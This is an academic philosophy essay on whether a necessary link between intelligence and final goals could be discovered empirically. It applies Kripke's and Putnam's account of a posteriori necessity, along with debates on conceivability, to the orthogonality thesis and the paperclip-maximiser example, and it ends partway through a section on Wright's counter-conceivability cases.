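# Whether a link between intelligence and final goals could be an a posteriori necessity

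## The claim that intelligence and final goals can be freely combined

In the philosophy of artificial intelligence, the orthogonality thesis is roughly the claim that an agent of any degree of intelligence could have almost any ultimate goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its standard wording in 2012, and it has since served as a premise in arguments that very capable machines could be dangerous. People would have little to fear from a superintelligence, a machine whose thinking far surpasses that of humans in practically every field, if high intelligence brought good aims with it, whereas if the thesis is true, such a machine might just as well devote itself to making paperclips.

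Much of the thesis's appeal comes from how easy such a machine is to picture, but being able to picture something is imperfect evidence that it is possible. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that some truths could not have been otherwise but can be known only through experience, such as that water is H2O. Philosophers call these truths a posteriori necessities, and a link between intelligence and goals might be one. The literature on the thesis has hardly addressed this question, and answering it requires being precise about what the thesis claims and which sense of "possible" is meant.

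### Bostrom's terms

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) states the thesis by calling intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph, so a position on one doesn't restrict the position on the other. Bostrom explains that, in principle, an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could have more or less any goal.

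Bostrom deliberately defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which means working out how to bring about a given result. He borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way except when they fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still plan his life around the preference with perfect skill, and so would count as intelligent in the sense the thesis uses.

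Some philosophers think this is too thin. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence of Bostrom's kind but doubt it for general intelligence, the kind humans have, at a higher level. Humans reflect on their goals and sometimes drop them, so a mind that outdoes humans across the board should be able to do so too. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that being able to revise one's goals does not supply a motive to do it. If a machine's goal is to make paperclips, giving up that goal is a bad move by the machine's own standard, because fewer paperclips would result. Dung's reply seems right if only the goals a machine already has can motivate it, but an opponent may deny that. Redefining "intelligence" cannot settle the dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Orthogonality Thesis*,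 a reference article on the Alignment Forum, that a definition contrived to exclude paperclip maximisers would not make them any less powerful.

Bostrom never formally defines a final goal. He glosses the term as "purposes", writes of an agent's "sole fundamental goal" and of what it cares about "intrinsically", and contrasts final goals with subgoals, which an agent adopts and discards as means. A final goal, then, is what an agent pursues for its own sake. Money is a final goal for a miser, for example, while most people want it for what it buys. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, defends the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He offers an informal test for whether an agent has goals at all, namely whether it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is one of its goals.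 The test identifies goals by behaviour and doesn't specify what a goal is inside the agent.

### From conceiving to building

Bostrom uses the word "possible" in several ways in his paper. He begins by saying that one can "easily conceive" of an artificial intelligence that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi for ever. He then describes a graph of intelligence against motivation on which each point represents a "logically possible" agent, subject to some weak constraints. In the thesis itself the agents are just "possible". He warns in a footnote that logical possibility does not make it practically easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. In the conclusion, however, he turns to what can be built, and says that it is "no less possible", and probably easier, to build a superintelligence that values nothing but the digits of pi than to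 build one that values human welfare.

Later writers understand the claim in different ways. The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) moves within two sentences from saying that the paperclip maximiser seems logically consistent to saying that we can imagine it. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) calls a superintelligence with a corrupt objective "a coherent possibility, not a contradiction in terms". Yudkowsky makes a much stronger claim about the space of possible designs, which is supposed to be true in practice and not by definition. Armstrong also treats the question as mainly empirical. Evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for another.

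Two distinctions are needed here, and they are easy to confuse. The first is about how a truth can be known. A truth is *a priori* if ideal reasoning could establish it without any evidence from experience, and *a posteriori* otherwise. The second, between *necessary* and *contingent* truths, is about whether things could have been different. Philosophers usually explain necessity with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. In some worlds, for example, life never develops on Earth. A statement is necessary if it is true in every possible world, possible if it is true in at least one, and contingent if it is true in some and false in others.

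The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) explains why many philosophers now think that the a priori truths and the necessary truths are not the same. Gold has atomic number 79, and a substance with a different atomic number would not be gold, however much it looked like it. So the statement that gold has atomic number 79 is plausibly necessary, though it took chemistry to discover it. A truth can also be a priori without being necessary. Suppose someone stipulates that "Julius" names whoever in fact invented the zip. She then knows without research that Julius, if he existed, invented the zip, but Julius could have become a salesman instead.

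Possibility comes in grades. The examples in the middle column below come from the same encyclopedia entry, and the last column applies each grade to the paperclip maximiser.

| Kind of possibility | Something it excludes | What it would take for a superintelligent paperclip maximiser to be possible |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | A married bachelor, because of what the words mean | The description contains no contradiction |
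| Metaphysical | Your having been born of different parents, since that child would not be you | At least one possible world, with whatever laws of nature, contains such a machine |
| Nomological | Travel faster than light, because a law of nature forbids it | At least one world with our laws of nature contains such a machine |
| Practical | Flying from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built the plane | People could make one with the means they have |

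On the usual view, each row allows fewer possibilities than the row above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* gives a particle that travels faster than light as an example of something metaphysically possible but physically impossible. A minority of philosophers, the necessitarians, deny this because they hold that a property such as mass has its causal powers essentially, so anything obeying different laws would have some other property that resembles mass. If they are right, the metaphysical and nomological rows allow the same possibilities, and any law of nature that tied intelligence to goals would be as necessary as gold's atomic number.

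Nomological possibility matters most for a warning about machines, because a machine that could exist only under different laws of physics threatens nobody. Conceiving of the machine bears most directly on whether its description is free of contradiction. If there were a hidden link between intelligence and goals, the description could be free of contradiction and still fit nothing in any possible world.

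### Pairs, and the claim that would contradict the thesis

The thesis can be written as a claim about pairs. Take a level of intelligence *i* and a final goal *g*. Then, for more or less every pair (*i*, *g*):

◇∃x (x has intelligence *i* and x has final goal *g*)

where ◇ means "it is possible that" and ∃x means "there is an x such that". Müller and Cannon illustrate the idea with chess computers, which vary in strength while their goal stays the same. They doubt, reasonably, that either intelligence or goals lie along a single dimension, but the formula does not need them to. Armstrong simplifies it further. Since one can always make an agent stupider, the only interesting pairs are those in which the intelligence is high.

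The thesis requires only that at least one agent be possible for each pair of an intelligence level and a final goal. Yudkowsky stresses that it is a claim about the whole space of possible designs, not about each individual design. For example, AIXI-tl, a theoretical design for a learning agent, can care only about functions of its own sensory input, such as a reward signal. This is consistent with the thesis as long as some other design can care about diamonds or paperclips.

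The thesis also doesn't specify how likely a given pairing is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers mistake "orthogonal" for "uncorrelated", when the usual arguments support only the view that logic and physics rule out almost no pairing. The same distinction weakens some criticisms of the thesis. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that sensitivity to ethical considerations may develop together with general problem-solving ability and be hard to remove without damage. That could make a wicked superintelligence improbable, but Dung observes that it wouldn't refute the thesis, because such an agent would still be possible.

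What would contradict the thesis is a *linking claim*: necessarily, any agent above some level of intelligence has, or lacks, final goals of a certain kind. With □ for "necessarily", ∀x for "for every x", *n* for the threshold and K for the kind of goal, the version on which agents must have the goal is

□∀x (if x has intelligence above *n*, then x has a final goal of kind K)

and the version on which they must lack it puts "no final goal" in place of "a final goal". On Bostrom's graph a linking claim marks out a region that no possible agent occupies. Because the thesis covers only "more or less" every pair, the region has to be a substantial one.

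The weakest linking claim is an *exclusion*, which holds that no agent above the threshold has goals of kind K. Yudkowsky reports, while cautioning that he may have the view wrong, that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives significant probability to one such claim, that only certain goals could survive a powerful system's reflection on itself. Goals friendly to humans might be among those that could not survive, so a link between intelligence and goals could be bad news, though people tend to imagine that any such link would be good.

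A *requirement* is a claim that every agent above the threshold has some goal of kind K. The usual candidate is a moral goal. If there are moral truths, a superintelligence would presumably know them, and if nobody can sincerely judge an act right without being moved to do it, every superintelligence has some moral motivation. Such an agent might also care about paperclips, but it could not care only about them.

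*Convergence* is the boldest claim, that all sufficiently intelligent agents share the same final goals. Yudkowsky illustrates it with an AI built to make paperclips that, on reflection, rejects that goal as stupid and comes to value all sapient life. Convergence on a goal implies a requirement that every such agent have it, and that requirement excludes all single-minded agents who lack it. So an opponent of the thesis needs to establish only a broad enough exclusion. Convergence differs from what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival, which is compatible with any final goals.

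*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values. It argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is plausible as a description of organisms, but calling evolved intelligence "inherently" value-laden does not establish a linking claim. That requires the further premise that nothing could be intelligent without having evolved, or at least without needs like those of evolved things.

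### The exceptions that defenders accept

Armstrong, who defends the orthogonality thesis, writes that "the Orthogonality thesis, taken literally, is false." Bostrom already allows for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for very complex motivations. An agent may have to integrate goals with its decision-making to count as having them, and that takes processing power. And an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

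Armstrong adds goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, either directly ("I want to be much less efficient!") or indirectly, as when someone wants to impress people who want him to be less efficient. He also excludes goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or one that the agent needs twenty years to consult. Yudkowsky excludes goals that dictate how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. He also counts self-contradictory goals as intractable, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Armstrong is more permissive about these because he is asking whether an agent could have the goal, while Yudkowsky is asking whether it could make any progress towards it. Armstrong thinks an agent can set out to disprove a law of logic, as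 mathematicians have occasionally tried to show that classical logic is inconsistent.

These exceptions do not refute the thesis. The words "more or less" allow for them, though that would be a poor defence if the exceptions were large. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), a post on a personal blog, argues that they are. It observes that Bostrom's later text no longer calls the constraints "weak", and objects that indefinitely large swaths of possible goals cannot be combined with indefinitely large swaths of intelligence. That may well be correct if goals are counted one by one, since there is no end of goals too complicated for a given agent to store. But the memory limit only stops stupid agents from having complex goals, and clever agents can still have simple ones. The self-referring goals cause trouble because of their own peculiar content. None of the exceptions gives a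 reason to expect benevolence from a superintelligence, and none affects ordinary goals such as counting sand or making paperclips, which any substantial link between intelligence and final goals would have to constrain.

The accepted exceptions also all came from reasoning rather than experiment. Bostrom, Armstrong and Yudkowsky found them by considering what it takes to store a goal, or what a particular goal would require of the agent that had it.

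### Whether reflection would find a link

A long philosophical tradition holds that reflection will reveal no deeper link, because belief and motivation are separate. On the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. So no amount of knowledge, even about what is good, gives an agent a new aim by itself. Bostrom welcomes this support but does not rely on it. He argues that even if some beliefs do motivate on their own, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs. It might even be so alien that it has nothing like beliefs and desires.

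Each of these replies describes an agent that seems coherent, but the opponent can ask whether seeming coherent is enough. Antoine Arnauld put a similar question to Descartes in the seventeenth century. A man may be certain that a triangle is right-angled and still doubt that the square on its longest side equals the sum of the squares on the other two. If he concluded that a right-angled triangle could lack this property, he would be wrong. Someone who finds the superintelligent paperclip maximiser conceivable might likewise have missed a contradiction that a better reasoner would notice.

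The man in Arnauld's example can correct his mistake with a proof. No proof could have shown people that gold has atomic number 79, because they could not have discovered this just by reflecting on the idea of gold. Dung says that to undermine the thesis, someone would have to show that an agent cannot possess or acquire some problem-solving skills unless it has particular final goals. Someone might show this through a discovery about what problem-solving is, as well as by argument. This leaves open whether a claim linking intelligence to final goals could be necessarily true even though reflection alone could never reveal it.

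## How an empirical discovery can establish a necessary truth

In lectures at Princeton in 1970, later published as *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Kripke argued that the identities science discovers cannot be contingent. Philosophers had assumed that whatever science discovers could have been otherwise. According to *Kripke on Mind Body Identity* (2015), those who identified mental states with brain states compared this to the discovery that lightning is an electrical discharge or that water is H2O. They took all of these identities to be contingent truths that people learn from experience. Kripke's argument against them started from the way names work.

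### Names and identity

Kripke calls an expression a *rigid designator* if it refers to the same thing in every possible world where that thing exists, and never to anything else. Names are rigid designators. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) uses the example of Benjamin Franklin, who invented bifocals but might not have. His name refers to the same person whether we are talking about what he did or what he might have done instead. The description "the inventor of bifocals" is not rigid, because in a world where somebody else invented them, it refers to that person.

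Kripke combines this with a short proof that identity is never contingent, a result that the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus first derived in 1947. Here → means "if … then":

1. ∀x □(x = x). Everything is necessarily identical to itself.
2. ∀x∀y (x = y → (□(x = x) → □(x = y))). If x and y are the same thing, then whatever is true of x is true of y, including being necessarily identical to x.
3. ∀x∀y (x = y → □(x = y)). So if x and y are the same thing, they are necessarily the same thing.

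The proof is about things, not words, so it yields a necessarily true sentence only if the terms on both sides of the identity are rigid. The first Postmaster General was the inventor of bifocals, since both were Franklin, but this could easily have been false, because either description could have fitted someone else.

"Hesperus" was the name of a bright object in the evening sky and "Phosphorus" the name of one in the morning sky, and astronomers discovered that both are the planet Venus. If both names are rigid, each refers to Venus in every world where Venus exists, so Hesperus is Phosphorus in every world where it exists. Yet nobody could have discovered this by reasoning alone. Kripke grants that two different planets might have appeared in those two places, and that people might have given them those two names. But that would be a world where people used our words for other things,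 not one where Venus wasn't identical to itself.

### Water and Twin Earth

Kripke extended the argument from names to words for kinds of stuff, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam reached a similar view through a thought experiment. In *Meaning and Reference* (1973) he imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and rivers has a long chemical formula, abbreviated to XYZ. His longer treatment, *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975), adds that XYZ tastes like water and quenches thirst as water does. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that "water" meant the same on Twin Earth as on Earth, and would correct themselves after analysing the liquid.

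Putnam then considers the year 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the relevant chemistry. He imagines an Englishman called Oscar who has an exact double on Twin Earth, with the same thoughts and feelings. Putnam claims that Oscar's word "water" already referred only to H2O and his double's only to XYZ, though neither man could have told the two liquids apart.

This is because of how such words get their reference. Someone points to a glass and says "this liquid is water", meaning that anything else is water if it is the same liquid as this. Finding out what is the same liquid may take a long scientific investigation, so a speaker can use the word well without knowing what it covers. The rule also applies to other possible worlds. Something in another world is water only if it is the same liquid as the stuff actually in our glasses. A world with lakes of XYZ is possible, but Putnam denies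 that it is a world where water is XYZ. He says of water not being H2O, "It is conceivable but it isn't possible!" It is conceivable in the sense that we can imagine experiments that would convince us of it.

Putnam says that a definition of "water" given by pointing at a glass assumes the liquid in it is the same as most of what people have been calling water. If the glass turns out to contain gin, the speaker will withdraw the definition, and on Putnam's account other "fallback" conditions then decide what the word means.

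### Where the necessity comes from

Kripke gave the general form of these arguments in another lecture, "Identity and Necessity", using the lectern in front of him. For all anyone could know in advance, it might have been a block of ice. He looks at it, finds that it isn't cold, and concludes that it is wood. But given that it is wood, he says, that very lectern could not have been ice from the start, although someone could have put an ice lectern in its place. With P for "this lectern is not ice", the argument runs:

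1. If P, then necessarily P. (A priori.)
2. P. (Known from experience.)
3. Necessarily P. (So known from experience too.)

Observation establishes only the second premise of Kripke's argument, that the lectern is not made of ice. The first premise, that if the lectern is not made of ice then it could not have been made of ice, comes from philosophy. Without that conditional, no amount of observation could establish the necessity.

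In *Kripke on Epistemic and Metaphysical Possibility* (2005), Scott Soames explains why someone might believe the conditional. Some properties are essential, meaning that anything with such a property has it in every possible world where that thing exists. Being human is plausibly one. We know by reflection that if Kripke is human, he couldn't have existed without being human, but we need evidence to know that he is human and not, say, a clever robot. Evidence that he is human shows that a world where he is a robot, though coherently conceivable, was never possible. Soames concludes that our guide to what is possible is "conceivability plus knowledge of actuality".

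Soames finds in Kripke a second route to a posteriori necessities, meant to explain why we need evidence that Hesperus is Phosphorus, and rejects it. Before the discovery, people understood the sentence "Hesperus is Phosphorus" but had no good reason to accept it. According to the argument, they therefore had no good reason to believe what it expresses. Soames replies that people can believe something while rejecting a sentence that expresses it. Kripke himself supplied the example of Pierre, who accepts "Londres est jolie" but rejects "London is pretty" because he doesn't realise that the two sentences mean the same thing. If people believed what a sentence expresses exactly when they accepted the sentence, Pierre would both believe and not believe that London is pretty.

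Without that principle, Soames thinks, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" may be knowable a priori, since it expresses only the proposition that Venus is Venus. That would cast doubt on the most famous example of an a posteriori necessity, but it matters little for a link between intelligence and goals. Nobody thinks that "intelligence" and "caring about human welfare" are two names for one thing, so a defender of an a posteriori link has to take the essentialist route and defend a conditional.

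It is tempting to think that the conditional comes free with the theory of how words refer. Nathan Salmon denies this in *How Things Have to Be*. He reconstructs Putnam's argument about water as needing three premises:

- Necessarily, something is water if and only if it is a sample of the liquid that this is a sample of.
- This is a sample of a liquid, and it consists of H2O.
- If any sample of a liquid has a certain chemical composition, then necessarily every sample of that liquid has it.

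The first premise is the theory of reference and the second is chemistry. Together they don't entail that water had to be H2O, as Salmon shows with an example. Let "earthliquid" abbreviate "the liquid that covers most of the Earth's surface". We learned by observation that water is earthliquid, but in a possible world where methane covers most of the Earth, water is not earthliquid. So a theory of reference plus an observation can yield a truth that is only contingent. Only the third premise treats chemical composition differently from location, and Salmon regards it as a substantial metaphysical claim that Putnam assumed without acknowledging it. An earlier paper, *How Not to Derive Essentialism from the Theory of Reference* (1979), raises a similar objection to a derivation in one of Kripke's footnotes.

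Most philosophers have accepted Salmon's point, but Haukioja (2014), in *On deriving essentialism from the theory of reference*, questions whether a separate essentialist premise is needed and offers an explanation that relies on assumptions about what the words mean. Alan Sidelle goes further. In *Necessity, Essence, and Individuation* (1989), he argues that if there are a posteriori necessities, the best explanation is that we make them necessary by convention. His dissertation, *Necessity and Essence*, calls these conventions "general principles of individuation". On this account, we have tacitly decided to call something in an imagined situation "water" only if it has the chemical make-up of our actual samples. A community that went by taste and appearance instead would say that water could have been XYZ, and would not be mistaken about any liquid.

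The dispute affects which machines we should consider possible. Suppose it turned out that every superintelligence necessarily has a moral goal. If this necessity comes from the essence of intelligence, a superintelligence without a moral goal is impossible. If it comes from convention, people have merely decided not to call such a machine intelligent, and the machine itself may be possible, just as a lake of XYZ is possible even though we wouldn't call it water.

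I don't think either side has won. Filipe Drapeau Vieira Contim argues that the most developed version of conventionalism, the two-dimensional semantics of David Chalmers and Frank Jackson, can't reproduce the rigidity of the terms in Kripke's examples. On the other side, *Externalism without Essentialism* holds that Kripke's essentialism is untenable given how scientists classify things, and reports that Putnam later distanced himself from it. But both sides agree that chemists did not discover the conditional in a laboratory.

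### Filling in the schema for intelligence

Kripke's best-known examples are identities. "Water is H2O", read as an identity, implies that, necessarily, something is water if and only if it is H2O. Other a posteriori necessities hold in only one direction. Necessarily, whatever is water contains hydrogen, but many things that contain hydrogen, such as petrol, are not water. Soames discusses another of Kripke's examples, that cats are animals. Salmon's reconstruction of Putnam also ends with a one-directional claim, that necessarily whatever is water consists of H2O.

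A linking claim has this one-way form too, since it leaves open whether agents below the threshold have the goal. Its defender therefore doesn't have to say that being intelligent and having the goal are the same thing, which would be much harder to believe. But the defender then can't use the proof of the necessity of identity, because the linking claim is not an identity claim.

None of these philosophers applies the schema to intelligence and final goals. The table shows what such an application would look like, next to the case of water, with the blanks in square brackets.

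| Step | Water | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| What the word refers to | Whatever liquid these samples are | Whatever underlying nature [these cases] share |
| Empirical finding | The samples consist of H2O | The cases share [a certain mechanism] |
| A priori conditional | If a liquid's samples consist of H2O, then necessarily all its samples do | If the cases share that mechanism, then necessarily every agent above level *n* has it, because [some argument] |
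| What the nature involves | H2O contains hydrogen | Necessarily, any agent above level *n* with that mechanism has [a final goal of kind K] |
| Conclusion | Necessarily, whatever is water contains hydrogen | Necessarily, every agent above level *n* has a final goal of kind K |

It isn't obvious which cases belong in the top row. Humans presumably do, and perhaps crows and language models, but these may have no important mechanism in common. If they don't, trying to pick out a hidden nature would fail, as it would if someone tried to define "water" by pointing at a glass of gin. Bostrom defines intelligence as a skill, so anything with the skill qualifies, whatever is going on inside it, and the question of a hidden nature doesn't arise. We need a separate argument to show whether the ordinary word "intelligence" works more like "water".

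Setting the threshold *n* well above the human level creates another problem, because there are no samples of such intelligence to point to, whereas chemists had plenty of water to analyse. A defender would have to argue that the mechanism in known cases is also present at higher levels and could not be replaced by a different one.

The goal also has to be part of what the mechanism is, as hydrogen is part of what H2O is. If the mechanism merely *causes* systems that have it to acquire the goal, given our laws of nature, the link is only nomologically necessary, unless necessitarians are right that the laws could not have been different. A nomologically necessary link might still reassure people worried about machines, but it wouldn't be a necessity of Kripke's kind.

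### Explaining away the appearance of contingency

Someone who filled in every blank would still have to explain why a superintelligence that wants only paperclips seems possible if it is impossible. Most people find it easy to imagine one.

Kripke thinks that anyone who claims an a posteriori necessity must explain why it seems that things could have been otherwise. For example, heat is the motion of molecules, yet it seems that there could have been molecular motion without heat. Kripke says that there could really have been molecular motion that nobody *feels* as heat. There might have been creatures who got the sensation of heat from something else, or who never got it at all. Because we normally identify heat by the sensation, we mistake the absence of the sensation for the absence of heat.

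He then asks whether the same explanation works for pain. Some philosophers held that pain just is the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre. Kripke takes both "pain" and "C-fibre firing" to be rigid, so if the identity is true, it is necessary, and C-fibres could not fire without pain. Yet it seems that they could. We can't explain this away by saying that we are really imagining C-fibre firing that nobody feels as pain, because a pain that nobody feels as pain is not a pain. Heat can exist without the sensation of heat, so we can confuse the two, but pain *is* a sensation, so there is nothing for us to have confused it with.

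Kripke illustrates the point by asking what God would have to do to create the world. To create heat, God would only have to set the molecules moving. Creating animals that feel the motion as warmth would be a further task. To create C-fibre firing, God would only have to create C-fibres and stimulate them, and it seems that He would then have to do something more to make it hurt. If so, the pain and the firing are distinct. Kripke doesn't claim to have refuted every form of the theory, and says that the failure of the usual explanations is "no proof that no moves are available".

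Some philosophers think that the apparent contingency of an identity statement about pain need not count against it. Pérez Otero (2007), in *An Evaluation of Kripke's Account of the Illusion of Contingency*, points out that Kripke also offers a simpler explanation of why necessary truths can seem contingent, which is that people confuse what they can't know a priori with what could have been false. This explanation works as well for pain as for heat. *Heat and Pain Identity Statements and the Imaginability Argument* objects that the comparison between heat and pain uses the two words unevenly.

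The defender of a linking claim faces the same choice of explanations. Following the model of heat, she can say that when people think they are imagining a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, they are really imagining a functional duplicate, which does everything an intelligent system does but by a different underlying mechanism, just as XYZ resembles water but has a different chemical composition. This explanation could work if intelligence has a hidden nature. But if intelligence is a skill, as Bostrom treats it, the explanation fails for much the same reason that it fails for pain. Anything that has the skill is intelligent, so people can't be imagining something that has the skill but lacks intelligence. She might instead say that what people imagine isn't really a final goal, but she would then need an account of what final goals really are.

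She can use Pérez Otero's simpler explanation in either case. She can say that the machine seems possible because reflection can't rule it out, and that people wrongly infer that nothing else could rule it out. But anyone who asserts an a posteriori necessity can say the same, however implausible the claim. So someone can use the explanation to defend a linking claim they already have reason to believe, but not as a reason to believe it.

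### Why a correlation is not enough

A minority of philosophers deny that there are any a posteriori necessities. Kripke considers a similar objection, that if heat might have turned out not to be molecular motion, then it might not have *been* molecular motion. He answers that the premise is loosely put. Heat could not have turned out to be anything else, he says, but someone with exactly our sensations might have been feeling something other than molecular motion.

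A defender of the minority view can accept this and split every example into two claims. One is a contingent fact that we learn from experience, such as that H2O fills our lakes, and the other is a necessary truth that we could have reached by reflection, such as that H2O is H2O. If every example could be split this way, nothing that we can know only through experience would be necessary. A linking claim would be necessary only if reflection could prove it, and a paperclip maximiser that ideal reflection could not rule out would be possible. I doubt that every example can be split. The claim that Kripke is human, if he exists, looks like a single claim about one man, and it seems both to be necessary and to require evidence.

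On the majority view, only the right kind of experience can contribute to knowledge of a necessity. Suppose researchers tested thousands of very different agents and found that every one above a certain level of intelligence cared about the welfare of others. They might reasonably conclude that all such agents do. To derive a linking claim from this by Kripke's schema, they would also need to know a priori that if all such agents care about others, then necessarily they all do.

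There is no reason to believe that conditional. Putnam mentions an old example, the terms "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which we can suppose apply to exactly the same animals. Nobody concludes that a creature with a heart and no kidneys is metaphysically impossible. The two organs might go together because of how animals evolved. Similarly, intelligence and concern for others might go together because of how the agents evolved or how people trained them. Testing another ten thousand agents would make the researchers more confident that the correlation holds, but it would give them no more reason to think that it *had* to hold. For that they would need an argument that caring about others is part of what it is to be intelligent, as containing hydrogen is part of what it is to be water.

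## Imagining a superintelligent paperclip maximiser and designing one

Thousands of tests could not show that intelligence and concern for others *must* go together, but showing that one can exist without the other also takes some argument. Some defenders of the orthogonality thesis ask us to imagine a superintelligence that wants only paperclips, and conclude that it is possible because we can imagine it. Others describe how such a machine might work. Describing a design is much better evidence than imagining the machine, though it establishes less than its defenders tend to claim.

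### What people do when they conceive of the machine

Philosophers use "conceivable" in several senses, and two distinctions matter here. A description is *negatively* conceivable if we find no contradiction in it, and *positively* conceivable if we can imagine a coherent situation, in some detail, that fits it. The other distinction concerns how well the conception stands up to scrutiny. A description is *prima facie* conceivable if it seems so after some thought, and *ideally* conceivable if no amount of better reasoning would change the verdict. ("Better reasoning" can't simply mean reasoning that is more reliable about what is possible, because the step from ideal conceivability to possibility would then be trivial.)

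| | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Prima facie | We think about "a superintelligence that wants only paperclips" and notice no contradiction | We picture such a machine at work and the picture seems to make sense |
| Ideal | No reasoner, however good, could find a contradiction | Someone could fill in every detail, including how the machine thinks, and the best reasoning would still confirm that it is superintelligent and wants only paperclips |

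People who say the machine is easy to conceive have usually done only what the top row describes. They have noticed no contradiction and perhaps pictured a few scenes.

People who imagine the paperclip maximiser generally leave out how it thinks, which is where a link between intelligence and goals would be. Every thought experiment leaves things out, but some omissions are harmless. For example, nobody who imagines a runaway tram needs to specify the alloy of the rails, because any ordinary alloy would do.

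### Links that reasoning has not yet found

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. Nobody has proved or disproved it, so we can't rule out either the conjecture or its denial, which makes both prima facie negatively conceivable. But truths of arithmetic hold in every possible world, so one of the two is impossible.

A linking claim is in the same position. It says that something is necessary, and in S5, the logic that most philosophers use for metaphysical possibility, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary:

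◇□p → □p

Suppose someone reasons, "I see no contradiction in a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, so it is possible." An opponent can reason, "I see no contradiction in a necessary link that excludes it, so such a link is possible", and in the modal logic S5 it follows that there is such a link. The two conclusions can't both be true, so failing to see a contradiction is poor evidence for either.

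Positive conceivability is a better guide, but it can also mislead. In the Grim Reaper paradox, which goes back to the philosopher José Benardete, you are alive just before noon and infinitely many reapers are waiting for you. Reaper 1 will kill you at 1 pm if you are still alive, reaper 2 at 12.30, reaper 3 at 12.15, and so on, and nothing else can kill you. You can't survive past noon, because at any later moment some reaper has already had his turn. But no reaper can have killed you, because you would first have had to survive all the higher-numbered reapers, any of whom would have killed you. The story contradicts itself, even though each reaper is easy to imagine and it seems they could all appear in one scene.

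We make a similar mistake about the paperclip maximiser when we imagine a brilliant planner, separately imagine something devoted to paperclips, and assume that one machine could therefore be both. Such a machine may well be possible, but imagining the two separately doesn't show that it is.

A contradiction of this kind would make the machine impossible, but the link would be a priori, like the property of right-angled triangles in Arnauld's example, rather than the a posteriori kind of necessity that Kripke described. Armstrong mentions one candidate, the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that every agent must act in accordance with other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. If Gewirth is right, anyone could in principle establish a link between agency and morality by reasoning alone. Most philosophers believe that his argument fails, but a longer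 one that nobody has thought of might succeed.

We haven't found a contradiction in the idea of a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, but if we have missed a link between intelligence and final goals, it could be either a priori or a posteriori. Even discovering the link in a laboratory might not show which kind it is, since experiments can draw attention to truths that someone could have proved without them, as computer searches sometimes do in mathematics. So anyone who suspects a hidden a posteriori link of the kind Kripke described has to explain why we couldn't find it through better philosophy.

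### How much detail an imagined case needs

In 1993, the philosopher Stephen Yablo defended conceivability as evidence of possibility. On his account, to conceive of something is to imagine a world that we take to make it true, so failing to rule out Goldbach's conjecture is not the same as conceiving of it. When we conceive of something, it appears possible to us. That appearance is evidence, though we may have to give it up if we learn a fact we had overlooked.

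Yablo thinks philosophers have found no serious alternative basis for claims about possibility. *Modal epistemology made concrete* calls this claim perhaps exaggerated and lists several alternatives, including accounts that start from knowledge of a thing's essence. Essence-based accounts seem unlikely to help with the paperclip maximiser, because the dispute is partly about what the essence of intelligence is, if it has one.

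Peter van Inwagen argued in 1998 that Yablo's standard, properly applied, gives us much less knowledge of possibility than philosophers suppose. He accepts that we have plenty of everyday knowledge about what is possible, but denies that we can justify philosophical claims far removed from it, according to *Van Inwagen's modal skepticism* (Hawke, 2009). One of his examples, recounted in *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021), is transparent iron. We can vividly imagine a scientist accepting a Nobel Prize for creating it and holding up a sample to a cheering audience. But the scene would look just the same if the sample were something else and the scientist were mistaken or a fraud. To exclude those alternatives, we would have to imagine the structure of the metal in enough detail to see that light would pass through it.

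The usual picture of a paperclip maximiser has the same weakness. We imagine a computer directing factories that cover the planet. This fits a machine that wants paperclips for their own sake, but it also fits one that makes them as a means to something else, or one that is very good at manufacturing and poor at everything else. If we simply add that the machine is superintelligent and has no other final goal, we are doing what the scientist does when he tells the audience that his sample is iron.

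Van Inwagen's argument removes a reason to believe that the machine is possible, but gives no reason to believe that it is impossible. Someone who applied the argument consistently would often have to suspend judgement. One could answer it by describing the machine's structure in more detail. Few people could say what arrangement of iron atoms would be transparent, but computer scientists can say a good deal about how a planner works, so they can supply some of that detail.

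### Clear conceptions of impossible things

Detail may not be enough either. In *Counter-Conceivability Again*, Wright (2018) examines what he calls the Counter-Conceivability Principle, which he finds behind Kripke's argument about pain. Roughly, the principle is that a lucid, detailed conception of how P might be false is a good though defeasible reason to think that P is not necessary. Wright offers two cases that challenge it.

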